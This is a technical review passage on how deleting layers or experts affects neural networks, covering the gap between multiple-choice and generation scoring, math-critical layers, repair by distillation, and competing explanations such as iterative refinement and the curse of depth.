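*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports a test of disabling experts in OLMoE, a 16-layer model that uses eight experts per token. Disabling seven of the eight in any one of five layers from the first ten raised average loss by less than 0.083, and perplexity by under 9 percent. The last layer was much more sensitive. Disabling two experts there raised perplexity by about 17 percent, and disabling seven raised it by about 54 percent. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern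 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the first 30 layers were fragile and the last 10 tolerant. The two studies tested different models and chose experts by different criteria, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

How much behaviour survives also depends on how the experimenter divides up the network. *Less is MoE* (2026) found that removing half the experts left a model with less than 23 percent of its original score on maths problems, regardless of how they were selected. Trimming the internal width of every expert by 25 to 50 percent barely lowered scores on most tasks.

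### What "largely retained" means

On average measures, premises 1 and 3 hold for most of the deep networks in these experiments. ViT-Base and the first layer of a language model are clear exceptions. The evidence that networks keep their behaviour after losing many layers together is weaker, and much of it depends on repairing the network afterwards. The experiments also use different criteria for whether a network has kept its behaviour.

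| Study and model | Removed | Repair | Measure | Amount retained | What "largely retained" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veit and colleagues: VGG, 15 layers | Any 1 layer | None | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 10 percent, the level of guessing | Nothing retained |
| Veit and colleagues: residual network, 54 modules | 1 module | None | Error, CIFAR-10 | No noticeable change for most modules | It classifies as many images correctly |
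| Same network | 10 modules | None | Error, CIFAR-10 | About 0.2, against about 0.06 for an intact network | Four images in five are still right, with three times the mistakes |
| Belrose and colleagues: Pythia 6.9B, 32 layers | Any 1 layer except the first | None | Perplexity, the Pile | Almost all | It predicts text about as well, though perhaps with different predictions |
| Lad and colleagues: GPT-2 and Pythia, 12 to 48 layers | 1 layer, or 1 swap of neighbours | None | Top-token agreement | 72 to 95 percent | Its first choice of next token is usually the same |
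| Sun and colleagues: Llama-2-7B, 32 layers | A few middle layers | None | Median of five rescaled benchmarks | Gradual decline | Its typical score is well above guessing, while maths may fall further |
| Gromov and colleagues: Llama-2 models, 32 to 80 layers | Up to about half | None | Accuracy, MMLU | Nearly all, until a sudden collapse | It still picks the right option out of four |
| Same models | Up to about half | Brief training | Accuracy, MMLU | Slightly more, with a slightly later collapse | The same, after the remaining layers have adapted |
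| Gromov and colleagues: Llama-2-70B, 80 layers | Up to 80 percent | Brief training | Loss on web text | Slow, steady worsening | It predicts ordinary text fairly well, even where MMLU is at chance |
| Viespoli and Nanni: DINOv2, 40 layers | 10 layers | None | Accuracy, ImageNet | 98.4 percent of the intact score | It classifies almost as many images correctly |
| Viespoli and Nanni: ViT-Base, 12 layers | 4 layers | None | Accuracy, ImageNet | 3.3 percent accuracy, against 80.3 intact | Almost nothing retained |
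| Viespoli and Nanni: DINOv2, 80 attention parts and MLPs | 40 parts | New classifier only | Median accuracy, 12 datasets | 98.0 percent of the intact score | A new classifier can still use what the network produces |

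## Which abilities fail while average scores hold up?

Most of the tests behind the table above ask a model to choose from a list of options or score how well it predicts each token in an existing text. People usually want a language model to write the whole answer itself. In tests that require this, removing even one layer can destroy an ability while multiple-choice scores barely change.

### One set of questions, two ways of scoring

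Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the results on MMLU in more than one way. Likelihood scoring checks which of the supplied answers the model assigns the highest probability, and under this method only removing the earliest layers did much harm. Under generation, where the model writes until it reaches a final answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially. Because the questions and models were the same, the difference comes from how the models had to answer.

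An invented example shows how both results can be true of one model. Suppose that, after losing a layer, a model gives "The" a probability of 50 percent as the first token of its answer, "B" 20 percent, "C" 10 percent, and "A" and "D" 5 percent each. The right answer is B. Likelihood scoring compares only the four letters, so the model passes. If the model has to generate its answer, it probably starts with "The" and may or may not reach B.

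The gap can be very large. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed either eight attention parts or eight MLPs from Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Intact | Without 8 attention parts | Without 8 MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice benchmarks, average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Five generation benchmarks, average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
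| GSM8K (school maths problems, generated) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the attention parts were superfluous and the MLPs nearly so.

He and colleagues trace the gap to the last step of the calculation, which turns a score z for each token into a probability:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ exp(z_u / T)

If a deletion changes the gap between two tokens' scores by δ, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp(δ/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. At T = 1, changing the gap by 3 changes the ratio by a factor of about 20. In their measurements, removing a part usually left the stream and the list of scores pointing in almost the same direction, but the probabilities shifted a great deal. This explains why a model that samples its tokens would go wrong. It can't explain why a model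 fails when it always takes its top token, because converting scores to probabilities never changes which token ranks first. In that case, the deletion must have changed the order of the scores themselves.

A parallel experiment suggests that the model's ranking of possible answers often changes only slightly. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, deleted half of the individual weights in Qwen3-8B, not whole layers, and asked it factual questions in several languages. Among questions that the intact model could answer both by picking the right answer and by writing it, the damaged model could still pick the answer but no longer write it for 12 percent in English, 39 percent in Swahili and 50 percent in Bengali. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically slipped to third or fourth place in the model's ranking. Accuracy on the model's top answer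 fell from 46.9 to 37.8 percent, but the share of questions for which at least one of ten sampled answers was right fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 percent.

The scores also make some of these failures look worse than they are. When the models were asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact one wrote "Around 1427". The damaged one wrote "the 15th century", which was marked wrong.

### Layers that matter for maths

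Song and colleagues' results also differ by task. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In key-value retrieval, it looks up an entry in a stored list. MathQA is a multiple-choice maths test.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Largest loss of accuracy | Where removal does most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 0.3 | Early layers |
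| Key-value retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 0.8 | First few layers |
| MathQA | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 0.06 | Early and middle layers |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | Generation | 0.6 or more | Early and middle layers |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Generation | More than 0.5 | Several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 |

It would be easy to read this table as showing that maths needs the deeper layers and common sense doesn't. But Llama-3.1-8B lost at most 0.06 on MathQA and ten times as much on GSM8K, and both are maths tests. Writing out a solution seems to matter at least as much as the subject. (A model whose intact score is low also has less to lose, which may be part of the reason for the small drop on MathQA.)

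Layer 35 is the last layer of Qwen3-8B. Earlier deletion experiments had already found that removing layers near the ends of a network does more damage than removing middle layers, so layer 35's importance on GSM8K may have nothing to do with reasoning. Song and colleagues do, however, trace the damage there to a small number of attention heads. The importance of layers 6 and 23 is harder to explain by their position.

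Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, compared maths with factual recall, using tasks that both required the model to generate its answer. They removed one layer at a time from four versions each of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. Removing certain layers, mainly layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, reduced accuracy by 60 to 80 percent on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder problems. These layers were the same across nearly all the versions and at every level of difficulty. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were 10 to 30 percent.

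The damaged models still wrote fluently. On one problem, they planned the solution correctly but made arithmetic errors. The problem was to find how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The intact Qwen calculated 0.4 pages per minute, then 300 minutes, then 5 hours. Without layer 23, it set up the problem the same way and reached 0.4 pages per minute, but gave 120/0.4 as 2,400 and 2,400/60 as 30. Llama without layer 15 gave 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

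Nepal and colleagues found no layer whose loss stands out on TriviaQA, which is some evidence that layer 23 is specialised for maths. If losing layer 23 hurt maths only because maths problems are harder and so make any damage more visible, it would also be the worst layer to lose on TriviaQA, by a smaller margin. Difficulty may still explain part of the result, because a maths solution is long and a trivia answer is short. The case for specialisation would be stronger if another layer in the same model were critical for recall but dispensable for maths.

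These results limit premise 3, the claim that most layers can be removed individually without destroying a behaviour. The premise may hold even on GSM8K, but the exceptions are no longer confined to the ends of the network. Layer 23 is also unlike a computer's power supply, because without it the model still writes fluent English and answers most of the trivia questions it could answer before. The argument that unneeded layers are uninformative therefore gives no reason to ignore layer 23 when studying how the model does arithmetic.

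### How errors compound

Correctness shrinks over a long answer in the same way as agreement with the intact model does. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, the chance that an answer of t steps is right throughout is

P = p^t

If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it will get all the steps of a 100-step answer right about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to about 90 percent. A deletion that lowers per-step accuracy from 99.9 to 99 percent would therefore barely change the score on a test of single steps, but would more than halve the success rate on 100-step answers.

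Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The task length H at which a model has an even chance of success is 693 steps when its accuracy per step is 99.9 percent, and 69 steps when it is 99 percent. Losing less than one percentage point of accuracy per step therefore makes the longest task the model can manage about ten times shorter.

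In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue from earlier studies that the formula is too pessimistic. Only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and the rest become easier to predict as a text goes on. Models also correct some of their own errors, and many slips, such as choosing a synonym, do no harm. On this view, the t in the formula should count only the few decisions that matter, not every token. They have not measured the quantities in their own model together on one benchmark, so they explain why the simple formula overstates the problem but not by how much.

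In another respect the formula is too optimistic, because errors cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, was fully correct less than half the time. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and the more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the next steps were. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not have this weakness.

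Removing layers damages arithmetic even when the answer is a single token, so the losses on GSM8K probably aren't due only to small errors building up over long answers. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, using sums with one-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. The intact Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right digit the highest probability in 96 percent of cases. With seven of its 28 layers removed, it did so in 37 percent. When the model had to write a free-form answer to the same sums, accuracy fell from 80 to 22 percent.

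So the ability to do a single step was badly damaged, and the failures compounded over several steps. If a problem needs three such steps, success rates of 96 and 37 percent per step become 88 and 5 percent for the whole problem. Single steps in code seem to suffer too. Shrestha and colleagues gave the model 200 Python expressions that each lacked one closing bracket, and its accuracy at supplying the bracket fell from 85 to 40 percent. Among written tasks, removing certain single layers sharply lowered scores on maths and programming, while scores on summarising news articles mostly held up.

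### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models are the hardest test, since they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two of them, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined slowly as they removed more layers, but its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, dropped sharply after they removed one layer and was near zero after they removed a tenth of the layers.

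How much the first removal harms performance depends on the setup. When researchers varied the reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-8B with one layer missing still did better with longer reasoning. With two or three layers missing, the extra tokens barely helped. The s1.1-7B model lost much of the benefit of longer reasoning after one removal and all of it after two.

Many of the damaged models repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it repeated a 30-token passage at least ten times. With one layer missing, the share of looping answers rose from 30 to 83 percent for s1.1-7B and from 10 to 40 percent for Qwen3-8B. With two missing, every answer from Qwen3-8B looped. Changing the sampling settings to discourage repetition reduced accuracy. The damaged s1.1-7B also checked its results about 0.9 times per answer, down from 2.2. If checking protects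 reasoning models from their own earlier mistakes, removing a layer may both cause more errors and leave more of them uncorrected.

Looping can't be the whole explanation, because Shrestha and colleagues found layers whose removal ruined maths and code while the text stayed fluent. They also found a layer in Mistral whose removal made the model ramble on after a correct solution, without lowering its score.

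Wang and colleagues removed each layer in turn, tested the models on AIME24, and found that almost every layer mattered. They conclude that reasoning depends on layers throughout the network. Nepal and colleagues had concluded that it is concentrated in a few layers. The models were related, since s1.1-7B, which Wang and colleagues tested, is descended from the Qwen-2.5 model that Nepal and colleagues tested. The two findings are compatible if the easier problems in GSM8K reveal only the most important layers, while the competition problems in AIME24 also reveal smaller contributions. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so some of the differences between layers may be noise.

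If Wang and colleagues are right, their result is odd support for the view that organisation matters more than components. They infer that the ability is spread over many layers because removing those layers damages it, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from the fact that the model still works when layers are removed.

### Can training restore what was lost?

Defenders of depth pruning reply that these experiments test damaged models before any repair, which is often done by distillation, or training the smaller model to imitate the intact one. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) provides the best example of successful repair. Its developers cut a reasoning model from 12 to 9 billion parameters by removing whole layers and narrowing the rest, then trained it with more than 100 billion tokens of distillation and several rounds of reinforcement learning and similar methods. The smaller model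 performed comparably to the 12-billion-parameter model on most benchmarks, so a pruned model can reason well after this much training.

Repair that uses less compute restores much less of the lost ability. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and trained what was left on answers written by the intact versions. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90 percent of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on written tasks. They then made the training as favourable as they could by updating every weight and using only GSM8K practice problems. Qwen rose from 2.1 to 65.2 percent on GSM8K, compared with 89.4 when intact, and Llama rose from 0.9 to 51.5, compared with 79.3. Mistral reached only 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1 when intact, perhaps because more than half of the solutions it learned from were wrong. In separate runs, reinforcement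 learning raised Qwen from 33 to 42 percent of its intact score and Mistral from 40 to 61 percent, although Mistral got worse when training continued.

The repaired Qwen still made more arithmetic errors than the intact model. Shrestha and colleagues sorted 100 wrong GSM8K answers from each model. Almost the same number had faulty reasoning but correct arithmetic (66 and 67), while the number with sound reasoning but wrong arithmetic rose from 14 in the intact model to 23 in the repaired one.

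Fine-tuning was even more misleading for the long reasoning chains studied by Wang and colleagues. It nearly eliminated the loops, and s1.1-7B again checked its work about as often as it had before layers were removed, but accuracy did not fully recover. On one AIME problem, the pruned model correctly found that the prime was 17, then repeated one sentence until it reached its length limit. After fine-tuning, it wrote a tidy but incorrect solution based on the prime 11.

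Even extensive distillation may not restore arithmetic after layers are removed. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes a Llama-3.1-8B model that had half its layers removed and was then distilled on 94 billion tokens. When Shrestha and colleagues trained the published model a little further, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K and still hadn't recovered simple arithmetic. They treat this result as only suggestive. The model's developers had chosen which layers to remove by their effect on a common-sense test, and they got better results after more training on maths and code. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), from the same line of work, recommends narrowing layers over removing them for models of up to 15 billion parameters.

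Modest cuts are easier to repair. When Shrestha and colleagues removed only two layers from Qwen or Llama, the repaired models kept 80 to 90 percent of their average score on written tasks in five of six cases. In the sixth, Llama lost nearly all its ability to summarise.

Some layers can remain critical even after distillation, which might be expected to spread an ability over more layers. Song and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It scored higher on GSM8K and was slightly more robust in its deeper layers, but removing some of its early and middle layers still lowered its score by 0.6 or more. They also took the weights that write the attention part's result into the stream and restored the pre-distillation version one layer at a time, which lowered the score by at most 0.06. Most of what those weights contribute was apparently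 in place before distillation, which fits the finding of Nepal and colleagues that later training leaves the same layers critical.

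## Why can a network run without one of its layers?

When an experimenter deletes a layer, the skip connection still passes the stream to the next layer, but that doesn't explain why the stream holds a usable answer at the end. The remaining layers may have been sharing the deleted layer's work, or the deleted layer may have been doing very little. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument depends on the layers sharing work, because a network can lose an idle layer however the rest of it is organised.

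### Eight paths through three layers

Veit and colleagues explained their deletion results by rewriting a residual network as a collection of paths. Take an input x and three layers:

y₁ = x + f₁(x)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

Putting the first line into the second, and the result into the third, gives

y₂ = x + f₁(x) + f₂( x + f₁(x) )

y₃ = x + f₁(x) + f₂( x + f₁(x) ) + f₃( x + f₁(x) + f₂( x + f₁(x) ) )

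At each layer, data can go through the layer or around it, so three layers give 2³ = 8 paths from input to output. They are easiest to see if each layer simply multiplies its input by a number. With multipliers a, b and c for layers 1, 2 and 3,

y₃ = (1 + c)(1 + b)(1 + a)x = x + ax + bx + cx + bax + cax + cbx + cbax

Each term is one path. For example, cax goes through layers 1 and 3 and skips layer 2. Deleting layer 2 sets b to zero, which removes the four terms containing b and leaves x + ax + cx + cax. A plain chain has only the path cbax, which runs through every layer.

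Real layers are nonlinear, so f₂(x + f₁(x)) doesn't split neatly into a part that came through layer 1 and a part that went around it. The eight paths show where data can flow, but the network's output isn't a sum of eight separate outputs, one per path.

In a network of n modules, the number of paths that pass through exactly k of them is the binomial coefficient C(n, k). In the 54-module classifier that Veit and colleagues tested, the average path goes through 27 modules, and more than 95 percent of paths go through 19 to 35. But these typical paths had little influence on training. Veit and colleagues sampled paths of every length and measured the gradient, the signal training uses to adjust each weight, along each one. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as paths got longer. After allowing for the number of paths of each length, almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to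 17 modules, which make up 0.45 percent of the total.

They then trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen modules at a time, so its paths averaged about 11.5 modules. Its error was 5.96 percent, not significantly different from the ordinary network's 6.10 percent, so long paths were apparently unnecessary for training.

Deleting modules removes a larger share of long paths than of short ones. If d of n modules are deleted, the share of paths of length k that survives is C(n − d, k) / C(n, k). Deleting one module of 54 leaves 91 percent of the 5-module paths, 69 percent of the 17-module paths and half of the 27-module paths. Deleting ten leaves 34 percent, 1.5 percent and almost none, respectively. A network that relies mainly on short paths should therefore survive one deletion easily and get gradually worse with more, as this one did.

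The number of paths can't explain why some layers matter more than others. Deleting any one layer removes exactly half the paths, even though the first layer of a language model is critical and the twentieth usually isn't. A large gradient shows that a path mattered during training, but the trained network may not rely on it.

### Refining one estimate

The path view also doesn't explain how later layers can still work with the changed input they receive after a deletion. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) raised this objection in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* and proposed that neighbouring layers estimate the same features. The paper divides an image classifier into stages, which are runs of layers between the points where the size of the representation changes. The first layer of a stage makes a rough estimate of some features, such as simple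 shapes, and the other layers refine it. If one of these refining layers is missing, the next layer receives a slightly worse estimate of the same features in its usual format.

This view leads to a condition that researchers can test. Let A be the value that a feature is converging on, and aₖ its value after layer k of the stage. If every layer's estimate is right on average over many images, then

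E[aₖ − A] = 0

Subtracting the same equation for the previous layer gives E[aₖ − aₖ₋₁] = 0. The difference aₖ − aₖ₋₁ is what layer k added, so the layer's contribution must average zero, though it can raise the feature for some images and lower it for others.

Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer residual network with four stages. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero and its spread narrowed from layer to layer. The fourth stage seemed to underestimate its features.

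A zero average is fairly weak evidence of refinement, because a layer that introduced something entirely new would also average zero if it added 1 for half the images and subtracted 1 for the rest. The narrowing spread fits refinement better, but an error measured against a stage's own final output tends to shrink anyway because fewer changes remain.

If this account is right, removing or reordering layers within a stage should do little harm, and removing a layer that begins a new stage should do more. This matches the results of Veit and colleagues, whose classifier was harmed most by removing the modules that reduce the image's resolution.

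### Four stages in a language model

A transformer's residual stream stays the same size at every layer, so nothing in the architecture marks where one stage ends and the next begins. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages based on what the layers of trained models appear to do.

| Stage | What its layers do | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deletions and swaps do severe damage |
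| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning from the context | Meaning becomes easier to read from the stream, but the next token is still very uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and the prediction narrows |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that only add noise | Neurons that suppress particular tokens appear, MLP outputs grow, and the prediction narrows further |

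Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding, so removing it leaves the rest of the model with little information about the current token. They also found an early attention head in Pythia 2.8B that joins the pieces of words split into several tokens, such as "refurbishments".

To tell the middle stages apart, they trained simple classifiers to judge from the stream whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. They also used the logit lens, which decodes the stream after an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. At that point, the decoded predictions were still spread over many possible next tokens, and they began to narrow only from about halfway through the model. The stream apparently contains the word's meaning well before the model uses it to predict the next token.

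The third stage is the most relevant to layer removal, because its name implies that many parts contribute to the result. Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the activity of 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons that promote tokens did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. But the best single neurons, which suppress tokens, did about as well as the model, so even at this stage some individual parts carried a lot of the information.

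Deleting layers does severe damage at the ends of the network and mild damage in the middle, which fits the four stages. This fit is not an independent test of the hypothesis, because Lad and colleagues formed it partly to explain that pattern. The other signatures are better evidence because they come from intact models.

### Late layers that add little

On all of these accounts, a layer in the middle of the network does useful work that overlaps with its neighbours' work. Studies of more recent models suggest that many late layers do little. In Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, the size of the layers' contributions drops abruptly around the middle of the network, and later layers add far less than earlier ones. Skipping a late layer also affects what the model computes for later tokens much less than skipping an early one.

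Multi-step questions are a good test of whether late layers build on earlier ones. To say in which country the author of *Hamlet* was born, a model has to find the author and then the country. If it did this one step after another, questions with more steps should depend on deeper layers. A depth score can measure this:

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

In this formula, l is a layer's position and eₗ is how strongly it affects later computation, so d rises if deeper layers have more of the effect. But d did not rise with the number of steps in a set of factual questions, or with the difficulty of competition maths problems. Larger models also seem to spread the same computation over more layers. When researchers fitted linear maps from the residual stream of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to that of the 14-billion-parameter version, layers at the same relative depth matched best.

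*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) supports this, finding that the share of layers doing substantial work stayed roughly constant as models grew, and was no higher on harder tasks or in models trained to reason at length. These results are compatible with the finding that removing certain layers ruins arithmetic, because a model might use the same few essential layers for every sum, easy or hard.

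Small transformers trained from scratch on maths used more depth for longer problems, especially when they weren't also trained to predict the question. The shallow processing in large language models may therefore come partly from being trained to predict every token of ordinary text.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the depth a model uses varies with each token's difficulty. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a correction fitted for each layer, to read a prediction from each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the first layer's top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of these early guesses. Words such as "the" first became the top guess around layer 5 of 32, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer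 20. When the model recalled a name three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

Gupta and colleagues backed this up by taking the model's activity from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserting it while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they inserted the activity at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a late one. The early layers had apparently settled what kind of answer to give, and the late ones chose between the options.

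These results conflict less than they seem. Gupta and colleagues measured when a token first becomes readable, while the depth score measures how much each layer influences what follows. A token can also be hard to predict without needing several steps of reasoning. If the network settles common words early, deleting a late layer should mostly leave its predictions of those words unchanged. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia text, so averages over ordinary text would understate how useful late layers are for harder words.

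### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame weak late layers on where transformers rescale the stream. (This is a different team from the one that compared layers to painters.) Nearly all current language models use Pre-LN, which rescales a layer's input to a standard size before the layer reads it:

x_next = x + f( LN(x) )

LN, for layer normalisation, divides by σ, the typical size of the numbers in the stream. The stream itself never shrinks back, so σ grows as layers add to it. A given change in x then makes less and less difference to LN(x). The derivative of the whole layer is

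I + (∂f/∂LN)(∂LN/∂x)

where I is the identity, which stands for passing the input on unchanged. The second factor is proportional to 1/σ. When σ is large, only I is left, and the layer does almost nothing to the signal that passes through it.

How serious this is depends on how fast the stream grows. Sun, Song and colleagues prove that, if inputs and weights are random and independent, the stream's variance σ² grows at least in proportion to depth and at most exponentially. They show that very deep layers must approach the identity when growth is near the exponential limit, but their argument doesn't establish this for slower growth. In their measurements of Llama-2-7B, the late layers do come close to the identity.

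Their best evidence comes from two small Llama models, with 130 million parameters each, that differed only in where they rescaled the stream. In the Pre-LN model, the researchers could remove almost any layer after the first with little loss. In the Post-LN model, which rescales the stream after adding each layer's contribution, the early layers were dispensable and the late ones were critical. Both models had skip connections and the same number of paths, so the number of paths can't explain the difference.

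Late layers look weak partly because of geometry. Suppose every layer adds a contribution of the same size, in a direction unrelated to the others. The second contribution turns the running total by 45 degrees, but the twenty-fifth turns it by less than 12. Similarity between neighbouring layers therefore rises with depth even if no layer is idle. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared the residual stream with a null baseline and concluded that its redundancy comes from the architecture rather than a fault of training. Measurements in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) fit this explanation, since the stream's variance grew substantially with depth while the variance of the attention and MLP outputs grew only moderately.

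If the growing stream is the cause, controlling it should make late layers more useful. Sun, Song and colleagues tested LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the rescaled input of layer l by 1/√l, and obtained lower training loss in models with up to 7 billion parameters. But Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way and found that it used its late layers less than an ordinary model did. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested much deeper networks. Ordinary Pre-LN models stopped improving after 256 layers, as the curse of depth would suggest, but models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96.

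Kapl and colleagues made late layers more useful by growing the model during training, starting with a few layers and repeatedly inserting copies of the middle ones. The ordinary model reached its final accuracy on a reasoning task by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer, and their performance dropped more when late layers were skipped. One grown model scored 18.6 on maths word problems, compared with 13.8 for the ordinary model and 11.0 for one with LayerNorm Scaling, although all three predicted ordinary text about equally well. Late layers in this architecture can evidently contribute more than they do after standard training.

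The grown models were also less sensitive to swapping blocks of several layers, even though their late layers contributed more. Tolerance of reordering is therefore poor evidence that layers contribute little.

*CascadeFormer* (2026) links weak deep layers to the path structure that Veit and colleagues described. It cites earlier evidence that redundancy in attention layers stays stable throughout training, and takes this as a sign that the cause is structural. The experiments on growing networks suggest that the structure makes weak layers likely but not inevitable.

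### Averaging or working together?

Two studies from 2026 tested more directly how layers combine. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared three possibilities. Layers might build more and more abstract features, follow a smooth path in small steps, or act as an ensemble in which each makes its own noisy attempt at the same transformation.

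If the layers act as an ensemble, each of L layers supplies 1/L of the answer with its own independent error. The errors partly cancel, so the total error shrinks as 1/√L. Close to the best answer, loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should shrink as 1/L. If the layers instead act as smooth steps, this part should fall much faster, as 1/L³, once training has converged. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 models from an earlier scaling study and found that it fell as 1/L^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent.

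The residual stream also behaved like an ensemble. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers turned the stream by similar small angles for 99.6 percent of tokens, and successive contributions pointed in nearly unrelated directions. They would point the same way if the stream followed a smooth path.

If averaging were the whole explanation, removing any one layer from a 32-layer model would raise this part of its loss by only about 3 percent. Some layers matter far more than that, and Liu and colleagues found that the first and last layers behaved differently from the rest. They also think that layers may form groups with different jobs and average only within each group. In Pythia-12b, one group of layers seemed to retrieve stored information about the Space Needle, and a later group seemed to extract "Seattle" from it. Their evidence for averaging is indirect, because smooth steps also give a 1/L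 law when training is incomplete, and they can't rule out other mechanisms.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much layers depend on one another. Suppose layer i runs just before layer j on input h, and gᵢ and gⱼ are what they add. The joint part of their work is

δ = gⱼ( h + gᵢ(h) ) − gⱼ(h)

δ is the amount by which layer j's contribution changes because layer i ran first. If δ is zero, the two layers work independently. In the multiplier example, the joint part of layers 1 and 2 is exactly the path bax. For larger groups, Kim and Lim run every possible subset of the layers, then add and subtract the results to leave only the part that needs all the layers together.

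Kim and Lim tracked groups of two to six neighbouring layers through the training of seven models. The joint part always grew relative to what the last layer in the group wrote. For groups of six in Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.02 to 1.40 times that amount. They then subtracted the joint part during one run and a random change of the same size during another. Subtracting the joint part did more damage in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, while the random change only doubled it. The gap was sometimes tiny, as in Amber-7B, where the factors for groups of four were 1.1 and 1.04.

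This is strong evidence that neighbouring layers, at least, don't work independently. A network whose layers depend on each other can still work after losing one of them. Suppose the right answer is 20, the stream holds 10, and each of two layers closes 80 percent of whatever gap remains. The first adds 8, the second adds 1.6, and the stream ends at 19.6. If either layer is deleted, the stream ends at 18, which is still close. But if the second layer's contribution no longer depends on the first, both add 8 and the stream overshoots to 26. The network can do without either layer because the two depend heavily on each other.

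Kim and Lim's results are therefore evidence against the view that layers contribute independently, but they are consistent with the kind of refinement Greff and colleagues described, in which each layer responds to the output of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues could still be right that the layers' contributions point in unrelated directions, since a layer can depend on the one before it without changing the residual stream in the same direction.

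### Sharing work or doing little

The explanations differ in what they imply about distributed structure, meaning a function that many components carry jointly and none carries alone.

| Explanation | What it predicts for deletions | Does it imply distributed structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Many paths | Gradual decline as more layers go, whichever they are | No, because the paths exist whatever the layers do |
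| Iterative refinement | Little harm within a stage, more at the start of a new one | Yes, within each stage |
| Averaging | Any layer of a group costs about the same small amount | Yes, within each group |
| Four stages | Severe harm at the ends, little in the middle | Partly: work may be shared within a stage, but the stages have different jobs |
| Weak late layers | Late layers go cheaply, even several at once | No, only that those layers do little on the test |

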